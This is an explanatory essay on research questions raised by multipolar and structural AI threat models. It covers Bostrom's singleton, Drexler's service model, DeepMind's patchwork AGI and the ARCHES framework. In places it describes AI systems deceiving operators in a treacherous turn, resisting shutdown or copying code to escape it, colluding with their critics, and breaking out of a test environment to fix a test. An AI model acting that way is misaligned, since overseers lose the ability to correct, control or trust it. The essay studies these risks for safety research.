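# Research questions generated by multipolar and structural AI threat models

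## What is a multipolar or structural threat model, and how does it generate research questions?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Much of the field deals with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Work on that risk needs a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would happen, including who or what would cause it and what could prevent it. Researchers with different threat models tend to work on different problems.

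The threat model in which a single AI system takes over abruptly shaped most early alignment theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a slower danger, but it acknowledges that abrupt takeover and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI.

### One system pulls ahead

The takeover story starts with a claim about growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what happens when an AI system uses its intelligence to improve its own intelligence. He borrowed *k* from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement produces.

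If *k* is below one, self-improvement stalls, perhaps because each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes much compared with the billions of people already at work. If *k* is far above one, the first system with sustained returns rewrites its software and acquires vastly more hardware and its own advanced manufacturing before anyone else catches up. Yudkowsky defends this last case, known as a "hard takeoff", though he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

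A large enough lead gives its holder a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A holder who uses that advantage to stop everyone else from catching up becomes a *singleton*. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else.

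If a machine singleton is coming, the future depends on what one agent wants, and nobody gets a second try. Five questions then look urgent:

- **Specifying a goal:** How can designers state a goal, or have the system learn one, whose pursuit would really be good for people?
- **Goal stability:** How can a system that rewrites itself make sure that the rewritten version keeps the same goal?
- **The treacherous turn:** How could anyone tell a system that shares its makers' goals from one that cooperates only while it is weak?
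- **Corrigibility:** How can designers build a system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off?
- **Containment:** Can people keep a system smarter than themselves cut off from the world and still get any use out of it?

Malice isn't needed to explain the amount of deceit and resistance in that list. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that more resources help with nearly any goal, and that people are currently using those resources. An agent with almost any goal therefore has an incentive to mislead its operators and to resist changes to its design. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* adds that the timing depends on the system's strength, since a weak system gains more from trade and good behaviour, while a strong one can take what it wants. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*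 (2014) lists six supporting papers, including ones on corrigibility, value learning and reliable reasoning by self-improving systems, which together cover the parts of a single agent.

Coordination problems are mostly absent from singleton threat models because of how Bostrom defines a singleton. He held that the one property all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, including arms races. A race may therefore matter before a singleton forms, but afterwards the problem is gone by assumption because only one party is left. One of the fifteen chapters in *Superintelligence* is about multipolar scenarios.

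Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's core claim is that humans will lose control by default once anyone builds superhuman AI.

### Does a lead turn into world domination?

The weakest step in the story is probably the one from being ahead to being unstoppable. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold. He also thought that a firm that dominated the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He accepted that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could produce a decisive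 advantage, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that slow growth could also lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but he later found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had originally reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

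The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If everyone's progress then speeds up tenfold, and most new ideas are public, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of about four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas, which is roughly as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one at the old pace.

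Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread, but he guessed that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough. When a commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might be what counts, which would make the shrinking lead in time matter much less, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." The singleton picture therefore remains possible, but it depends on how concentrated progress turns out to be, and it is reasonable to ask what the dangers look like if progress is too widely spread to produce a singleton.

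### Multipolar worlds and structural risk

In a *multipolar* world, several AI systems, or groups that own them, hold comparable power. *Structural risk* comes from the incentives and relations among actors, and it can arise even when no actor is malicious or faulty. The two ideas often appear together, but structural risk has its own history in political science.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the structural view in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they found the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents too narrow. *Misuse* is a person using AI unethically, for instance to make a deepfake for political disruption. An *accident* is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain and suggest fixing one agent, either the malicious user or the careless engineer.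 But in many situations, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. On a prominent but disputed reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI could create similar pressure by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes it easy to track hidden missiles and submarines, even a purely defensive state may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI system.

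Incentives, in turn, influence AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit, and engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors.

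This example is less clear-cut than the railways. If that one team had left the brake on, the crash would probably not have happened, so the crash itself fails the structural test. The industry's general level of risk may pass, since many teams face the same pressure. Real failures usually mix malice, incompetence and incentives, so "structural" works better as a claim about what would reduce a risk than as a third category of events.

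### Number, speed and blame

People often use "multipolar" as shorthand for a whole package: many systems, slow growth and no villain. These are separate matters.

How many powerful decision-makers there are is not the same as how many AI systems there are. A million copies of a model that all answer to one world government are many systems and one singleton. (Bostrom says outright that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents.)

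How fast a scenario unfolds is a separate question from whether it is multipolar. Yudkowsky allowed that a global population of AI systems, as well as a single one, might reach the explosive range of *k*. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* opens with a grid that crosses unipolar and multipolar with slow and fast, and tells multipolar stories at both speeds. Kokotajlo tried to make the case for a slow, unipolar scenario.

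Critch's essay describes one imagined human extinction in two ways that place the blame differently. In the first, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant role but none chiefly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce gradually removed people from control and then drove them extinct. Critch regards these descriptions as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a body, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who blames the agents will try to give each of them a strong preference against pushing humans aside, while someone who blames the process will try to reduce the competitive pressure. Multipolar scenarios can also involve deliberate harm, and the disaster Kokotajlo came to find most plausible was a coup by many AI systems acting together.

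Number and speed are facts about the world, even if nobody knows them yet, but blame depends partly on how we choose to describe the problem. The way to judge a description is to ask which remedy would work.

### From a threat model to a question

A threat model generates research questions by specifying three things. The *unit of analysis* is what to study, such as a system, a user or a group of rival states. The *failure condition* is the outcome that counts as the harm. The *point of intervention* is where somebody could still act. Nearly all the resulting questions take the form "What could people do at this point to keep this unit from ending in that failure?"

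| Threat model | Unit of analysis | Failure condition | Point of intervention | A question it generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | One agent | It gains a decisive advantage and pursues goals people do not share | Its design, before it outgrows correction | How can designers make it accept correction? |
| Misuse | One user | The user causes mass harm with AI | Access to the system | Who should be able to use which capabilities? |
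| Nuclear crisis under AI surveillance | Rival states | A defensive state strikes first | Agreements and weapons deployments | What would convince each side that its deterrent is safe? |

Changing a threat model's unit of analysis changes the research it calls for. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, think their scenario calls for substantially different work: protecting human influence, measuring how much of it people have lost, and understanding interactions among many agents at the scale of a civilisation.

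With a threat model, researchers can also ask whether an old question still matters. Because harms are seldom certain, a question is *central* to a threat model if its answer noticeably changes the chance that the harm occurs, and *moot* if the harm is the same whatever the answer.

How much containment matters depends on the threat model. Suppose researchers discover a perfect box, from which no AI system can escape. If a laboratory holds the only copy of a dangerous system and the harm is its escape, the box prevents the harm. But suppose the developer has already sold copies to ten thousand companies, which use them to negotiate, hire and invest, and the harm is that competition among those companies pushes people out of every important decision. The box would not prevent this harm, because each company bought its copy to act in the market, and a company that sealed its copy away would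 lose business to one that did not.

This conclusion applies only to that threat model. The same developer may have a stronger, unreleased system, and containment is still central to addressing the threat of that system escaping.

The test can also mislead when applied to research, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what happens when one agent changes its behaviour, whereas everybody can adopt a research result. A safety method that did not reduce performance might spread through even a fiercely competitive market and prevent a harm that no single company could have prevented by itself. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider who would use the result, given their incentives. The perfect box fails the test because companies would not adopt something that stops their product from doing its job.

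### Some vocabulary from game theory

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, makes arguments about incentives precise by showing exactly how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. For example, two companies, A and B, might each choose whether to spend a year testing a new AI system or to release it now. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in arbitrary units.

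| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by releasing whether B tests (4 against 3) or releases (1 against 0). B faces the same numbers, so both release and each gets 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

Both companies would prefer the cell where both test and each gets 3. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the companies could have agreed to test but did not, the result is a *bargaining failure*, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have agreed on.

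*Mechanism design* starts from the outcome people want and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. In this example, a fine of 2 for releasing without tests is enough. A company that releases now gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival tests, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival releases. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies test and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, provided that somebody can detect an untested release and collect the money. That condition is hard to meet between states because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no overarching authority exists to impose the rule.

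### Four alternatives to the single agent

Four bodies of work focus on something other than a single powerful agent. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result for a given task. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts research problems by how many people are delegating responsibility to how many AI systems. Critch's 2021 essay on robust agent-agnostic processes describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Gradual disempowerment, the 2025 threat model of Kulveit and colleagues, is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, with no coordinated takeover.

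## What is there to align if advanced AI is a set of services?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI in which many separate systems can together do any task, without any single system having to do them all. It comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues against the usual picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which one agent can do nearly anything, improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. If nobody needs to build that agent, then nobody needs to get its goals right, which raises the question of what is left to align.

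### How development produces services

Drexler starts from how people make AI systems. Developers choose components, collect data, train a system, test it and release a version. The learning happens during development, so the released version can be fixed software. His standard example is machine translation. A good translation system may need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task is only to translate the text it is given. An *AI service* has a bounded task like this one, and the time and resources it uses are also bounded.

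Drexler uses Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* to explain why a very capable system would stay within its task. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Drexler points out that this includes small goals, for which the usual incentive to gather resources disappears. A system whose only goal is to translate one page with little computation gains nothing from acquiring a power station, and training that penalises wasted computation will tend to remove whatever doesn't help with the translation. He compares this specialisation to that of vehicles, since a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

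Agents are one kind of product in this model. A self-driving car is an agent, and people will want many systems like it. But Drexler denies that AI development needs a general agent at its centre.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, a system rewrites its own software. Drexler reasons that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research. One service might search for better network designs while another assembles training data and others run tests, each producing tools that the rest can use. Progress could become extremely fast without any of these systems modifying itself.

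Self-modification also looks like poor engineering when many copies of a system are in use. A thousand self-driving cars that send their data to one development centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as a car learning alone, and developers can test the improved software before any car receives it.

Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because services could do anything such an agent could, including developing new services. But so many people want to build AGI, he writes, that somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

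### One factory, many services

Suppose a company wants a battery factory. Drexler sketches an architecture for engineering design that fits the case well:

1. A conversational service asks the company about output, budget and location, and finishes when the company approves a brief.
2. A specification service turns the brief into technical requirements.
3. Several competing design services generate layouts, simulate them and score them against the requirements.
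4. Critique services look for fire hazards, hidden costs and anything that the neighbours would be likely to object to.
5. The company chooses a design, and construction services carry out separate work orders while a monitoring service compares the results with the plan.

Making the battery business succeed remains the goal of the people who run the company, and no component has that task. Drexler adds that human oversight needn't slow this process, since finding out what the client wants is part of designing anything.

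A design service could still go wrong by manipulating the company into accepting its design. Suppose a design is worth *V* to the company if built and nothing if rejected, and the company accepts it with probability *p*. If developers train the service to produce results in the world, its expected score is *p* × *V*. An honest presentation of a design worth 10, with a 60 percent chance of acceptance, has an expected score of 6. A manipulative presentation of a worse design, worth 8, with a 90 percent chance of acceptance, has an expected score of 7.2.

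Drexler proposes scoring the advice by its expected result *given that the client accepts it*. The scores then become 10 and 8 and no longer depend on *p*, so the service gains nothing from manipulation. But he warns that competition between vendors could bring the problem back, because a vendor's sales depend on *p*.

### What becomes central

The example depends on someone having divided the work into tasks that each end. Drexler thinks nearly all practical work can be divided this way. Translating the brief clearly can be, but it is much less obvious that managing the construction site for two years, through strikes, floods and a supplier's bankruptcy, can be. A central question for CAIS is how to divide such work so that no component needs an open-ended goal.

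Another question is how to oversee automated AI research. Drexler separates three roles for people. *Participation* means working inside the research loop, which may slow it down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results, and *monitoring* means watching information flows, resource use and the capabilities of the resulting systems. He argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so they need not give up either role even when research is very fast.

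That argument relies on basic research having little direct effect on the world. A hidden flaw in a training method may do no harm until a product inherits it, so monitors would have to find the flaw in the method or catch it in every product. Drexler leaves the details to future safety researchers.

The factory's critics are useful only if they don't collude with the designers. Drexler lists five conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and they translate into fairly specific design choices:

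| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part | Ten critics review each design |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | Any critic can stop a design |
| Systems share histories and aims | Histories and aims differ | Critics have different training data and earn credit for finding faults |
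| Systems decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once, mostly unobserved | Critics keep no memory of earlier designs |
| All of them know these facts | They lack that common knowledge | Each system receives only the files for its task |

These are design principles, and Drexler backs them with argument and no experiment. They do show that collusion is partly under the developer's control.

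A collection of rational services need not behave like a single agent. People in AI safety had often assumed that any system made of rational agents would, even without collusion, but Drexler calls the case for this extraordinarily weak. Suppose three critique services rank three sites. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. By majority vote A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the group's preferences are inconsistent even though each service's are consistent. An agent that maximises a *utility function* gives every outcome a number and picks the outcome with the highest, but no set of numbers fits this vote, since A's would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's.

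This proves only that a group of rational systems need not act as one agent. If the company lets one planning service overrule the vote and direct all the others, the group may consistently pursue that planner's objective. Drexler accepts that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he asks for research on when they would.

He largely sets aside the questions of how to write human values into one goal, how a self-modifying agent could keep that goal, and how to control an agent that resists correction, because he thinks people can have the benefits of AI without building such an agent.

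### Would agents win anyway?

If general agents work better than collections of services, companies will build them whatever the risk. The best-known argument that agents work better is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. A *tool AI* only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that tools will be less efficient and less valuable than agents because they have to wait for people. He also expects tools to be less intelligent, because deciding what to study next or how long to think is a choice of action, and a system that learns to act can learn to make such choices well.

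Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to tools than to services, because services can act on their own within a task. The construction services in the factory don't need approval for each step, and a research service can choose its own experiments within a budget. But the argument does threaten the boundary around each task, since a system must stop there even though continuing might be useful.

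*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can offer may be to use the tool itself as an agent, because the AI is one of the most effective resources its controller has. In the factory, a manager would receive that plan and could refuse it. Whether managers would refuse while their competitors accepted depends on their incentives, however the tasks are divided.

After discussing the model with Drexler over several months, AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the conclusions. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that it is also hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

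Ngo's hardest case was the chief executive. Running a company means handling hurricanes, politics and foreign markets over many years, and almost all of the work is thinking, so advising on the job is nearly as hard as doing it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had written a widely read summary of the report, expected people to keep making the important decisions, with AI advisers doing most of the work and a person checking that it made sense. Ngo thought this person would be more like a board of directors with the power to stop the AI. Both descriptions could be accurate. The disagreement is about how much control such a check gives, and it probably gives less as the adviser's reasons become harder to follow.

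Wei Dai asked what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to an execution service and giving the pair access to the internet. Shah first answered that both parts were bounded, so the combination wouldn't seek power for its own ends. Dai replied that a bounded planner, asked to cure cancer, could still produce a plan that involved deceiving or killing people. Shah agreed, but he thought dangerous subgoals would be easier to deal with in a plan than in the service itself, partly because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out.

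This seems to me the most important exchange in the dispute.

It attributes the factory's safety much more to the critics and the company's choice than to the small size of each task. A builder in a hurry could keep the small tasks and remove the checks.

Drexler hoped that people would have very capable services before anyone had a dangerous agent, and could use them to strengthen the world's defences. Dai also argued that this interval could be very short if connecting a few services is enough to make such an agent. Shah suspected that long-range planning would be unusually hard to build, because training methods at the time optimised over limited periods, but he agreed that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

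A more technical objection is that *end-to-end training* can discover shortcuts that a modular design rules out. In end-to-end training, developers train one system directly on the final result instead of building it from parts. Drexler asked what single training objective could cover conversation, driving and AI research. He also thought that separate components would learn more robustly. For example, a system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component that models human behaviour can learn about it from playgrounds.

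### The forecast after language models

Next-word prediction is one answer to Drexler's question about a single objective. Training one system to predict the next word across an enormous range of text turned out to teach it to translate, converse, write code and answer medical questions. Developers now start with a large model trained on broad data, called a *foundation model*, and adapt it to particular jobs.

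Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and admitted that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He also thought that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably develop them.

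He still thought his abstract model fitted events quite well. Developers specialise general models with further training and instructions, and they were already using language models to produce training data for others. The models had also learned a lot from fixed text without acting in the world, which counts somewhat against Gwern's claim that intelligence favours agents.

The shift from task-specific models to foundation models also matters for safety. With a separate model for every task, designers and critics would differ almost automatically. With foundation models, a company may fill all of these roles with copies of one model that have different instructions. A flaw in the original could then appear in both the designer and the critic that is supposed to catch it. Drexler replied in 2023 that developers can diversify models through training and prompting, which is true, but doing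 so now takes deliberate effort.

Agents have spread too. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes deployments that combine language models with planning, tools and persistent memory, singly and in groups. Persistent memory removes one of Drexler's protections against collusion. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, attributes the spread of agents to user demand, which makes building them good business. It also argues that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven, and cites an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

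The forecast that general agents would offer little extra value has therefore done badly. Drexler was more accurate about the division of labour, since developers do split large jobs among several agents. But the components are much more general and agent-like than the services he had in mind.

### General intelligence as a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the idea to a world with many AI agents. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Its *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

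They illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, D writes code to analyse trends, and A assembles the result. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. If agents can find one another, communicate through shared standards and buy one another's skills, such groups could form without anybody designing them. The agents might even set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs.

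The hypothesis rests partly on the weaknesses of individual models, and that part is now dated. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks of less than three hours. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so general ability may well arrive in a single model first. Their economic argument is still stronger, because a cheap specialist can be the sensible choice even when a general model could do the same job.

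Tomašev and colleagues keep Drexler's claim that general ability can come from coordination among limited parts, and they credit him for it. The main change is who designs the whole system. The battery company decides which services to use and how to connect them, but nobody designs an open market of agents. Drexler gave unplanned agent-like behaviour a short section near the end of his discussion of risks, while Tomašev and colleagues treat it as the main problem. They compare the task more to governing a system than to aligning a mind.

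Their proposal has four layers:

- **Market design:** Rules and prices shape what agents do to one another. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for making everyone else's searches worse, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged.
- **Baseline safety:** Each agent must meet minimum standards before it enters, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to interrupt it.
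- **Monitoring:** Overseers watch the whole network for dangerous patterns, with tools that can keep up with the agents.
- **Regulation:** Law assigns liability, insurers charge more for risky agents, and authorities prevent any group from gathering too much power.

Aligning individual agents therefore remains necessary, but it is only part of one layer. Pierucci and colleagues build on the proposal with a *governance graph*, a formal map of who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry penalties. They want rules that make compliance each agent's best choice, since agents that pass every test when tested alone may still drift into collusion.

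The market layer is hard to make both safe and useful. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, uses *sandbox economy* to mean a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade, and *permeability* to mean how far events inside and outside the sandbox can affect each other. A sealed sandbox would be safest but useless, because the agents' work has value only if it reaches the human economy. Each opening is also a possible route for harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people check important outputs before those outputs leave the sandbox, but concede that a capable network could produce too many to check.

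Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to pay certified agents higher prices, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Somebody has to run the certificates, fees and circuit breakers. If a powerful company or the network itself took control of them, it could switch them off or use them against others.

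A patchwork AGI might be even harder to recognise, because it may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusual amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes its own architecture for governing agent economies, but acknowledges that this architecture monitors only single agents and pairs and cannot find such clusters.

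Even a working detector of this kind would measure only ability, and Drexler's original point was that a system can be highly capable without being an agent. The group that writes the financial report may stop when the report is finished, however skilled it becomes. A more worrying network would keep working towards a result after its users had asked it to stop, and overseers would need a separate test for that.

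## How does alignment change when many people delegate to many systems?

A network of AI services could become impossible to stop even if none of its parts were especially intelligent or had goals of their own. In the 2020 report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger looked for definitions of danger that would cover both such a network and a single powerful machine. They observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with one person instructing one system, and asked what research arrangements with several people or systems would need.

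### Danger without an agent

Their main concept is *prepotence*. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity:** The change is at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppable to humanity:** No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Steering the change in a different direction doesn't count as stopping it.

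The second condition is strict. If people could stop a system by agreeing to, but never manage to agree, the system isn't prepotent.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This definition concerns what a system can do, whereas prepotence concerns what happens to the world once people deploy it. A superintelligence that people could still switch off would not be prepotent, but a system with one narrow skill might be. Critch and Krueger give the example of a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system and multiplying. They suggest three abilities that might each be enough for prepotence: outperforming the world's best scientists and engineers combined, replicating too fast for people to intervene, and persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

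Alignment with billions of people is hard to define because they want different things. Critch and Krueger therefore use a minimum that nearly everyone accepts, and call a prepotent system *misaligned* if humanity could not survive its deployment. Under this very low standard, a system that kept everyone alive in permanent captivity would not count as misaligned.

They expect prepotent systems to fail even this test by default, because of the *human fragility argument*. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. A prepotent system would change the planet on a global scale, and with no effort to make it safe, the resulting conditions would be close to arbitrary. Many kinds of change would eventually kill everyone if they kept accumulating.

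But companies sell AI systems that customers find useful, not systems chosen at random, and customers want breathable air. The argument is more convincing for side effects that no customer chooses, such as the combined pollution from thousands of automated factories. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated safety work would lower the risk but don't estimate by how much.

None of these definitions requires an AI system to want anything. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker, so an economy of automated companies can count as one system. A system can even become misaligned without changing. If a war destroys the resources people use to cope with a system's side effects, they may no longer be able to survive those effects.

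Developers can't directly test for a danger defined by its results, because the only certain test is to deploy the system. Critch and Krueger therefore propose research into how much computing power, data or communication bandwidth a group would need to build a prepotent system, so that outsiders could inspect any group that had enough. They warn that if such thresholds are published, many developers may stay just below them.

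### A grid of people and systems

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as *delegation*, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more systems. They name each arrangement by the number of people and then the number of systems, so *single/multi* delegation is one person relying on several systems. A company or government can count as single if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

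Delegation works only if people keep three abilities. *Comprehension* means understanding how a system works and what it will do, and *instruction* means telling it what it should do. *Control* means keeping or regaining command when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down. The 29 research directions fall into the resulting grid like this:

| Arrangement | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
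|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Twenty of the 29 directions involve only one stakeholder, which is surprising given that Critch and Krueger warn against that focus. This is partly because they list each direction under the simplest arrangement where it helps. For example, transparency research appears under single/single, even though several governments sharing a system would need it too.

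Single/multi control, the empty cell, has open problems but no research programme. Switching off many systems can be dangerous even when switching off any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage for a day without one doctor but not without all of them. A partial shutdown may be worse, because the systems still running may rely on those that have stopped. A pilot can normally take off safely, for example, but not if the air traffic controllers have stopped work. It is also unclear what shutting a system down means if it can first send a copy of its code to another system.

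*Relationship detection*, one of the single/multi research directions, would help people tell whether their AI systems are cooperating, competing or doing something more complicated. A war between systems could make the Earth uninhabitable, and an unexpected coalition could take power away from people. Even failed research would be informative, because if relations among powerful systems turned out to be too complex to make safe, researchers could advise governments to allow only one such system, or none.

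When several people share one system, they may need to talk about it privately. Suppose a committee member suspects that the system is misaligned and wants to propose a shutdown. The member may keep quiet if the committee might vote no and the system might detect the proposal and make itself harder to shut down. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system to ignore private discussions even if it has access to them, using methods that researchers developed to stop algorithms from discriminating. However, the committee might then never notice a leak. In another research direction, the system would model the committee's discussions so that it could fill in details the committee left out. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that these two aims conflict.

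### Jobs that people could keep

The last of the 29 directions, *human-compatible equilibria*, is to find roles in which nobody has a reason to replace a person with a machine. Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists in search rankings, so she pays a firm to design her layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm choose her headlines. Each step makes sense for Alice, but eventually the firm writes every post and she has no part in the blog.

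The formal version uses *program equilibrium*, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program to play a game for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own program after seeing the other's. This applies the idea of a Nash equilibrium to the choice of decision-maker instead of the choice of strategy.

To bring a person into this game, let *H* be the person, *P* a program that models how the person decides, and *Q* an AI system. The three form a human-compatible equilibrium if

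1. *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium, and
2. the way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent prediction of how *H* plays against *Q*.

Suppose a shop's human buyer earns it 10 a day by negotiating with a supplier's AI system, and the best software on the market would earn it 9. The shop has no reason to replace its buyer. If next year's software would earn 11, the shop has a reason, even though neither the buyer nor the supplier's system has changed. The guarantee therefore depends on which replacements we count. If we count only existing software, the guarantee can lapse whenever better software appears, but few people will ever qualify for it if we count every possible program.

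People might fail the test because they are slower than software or make worse decisions. They also can't establish trust by letting others inspect their minds, as programs can sometimes do with their code. One easy solution is a game that rewards only humans, which is roughly how laws that reserve jury service for people work. Critch and Krueger leave open whether any other kind of game would make people irreplaceable in practice.

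### Why one system becomes many

Someone could reply that all this can wait until one person can safely delegate to one powerful system. The *multiplicity thesis* is Critch and Krueger's reason for doubting it. It holds that soon after such delegation becomes possible, there will probably be incentives to add more people and more systems, through four pathways:

- Outsiders want to own or share control of something so powerful.
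- The creators disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed.
- The creators make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups see what is possible and build their own.

This is a claim about incentives, and a developer could resist some of them. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to sell copies of its system and prevent anyone else from catching up. But its own members could still come into conflict, so even a project on its way to becoming a singleton may have a multi/single problem.

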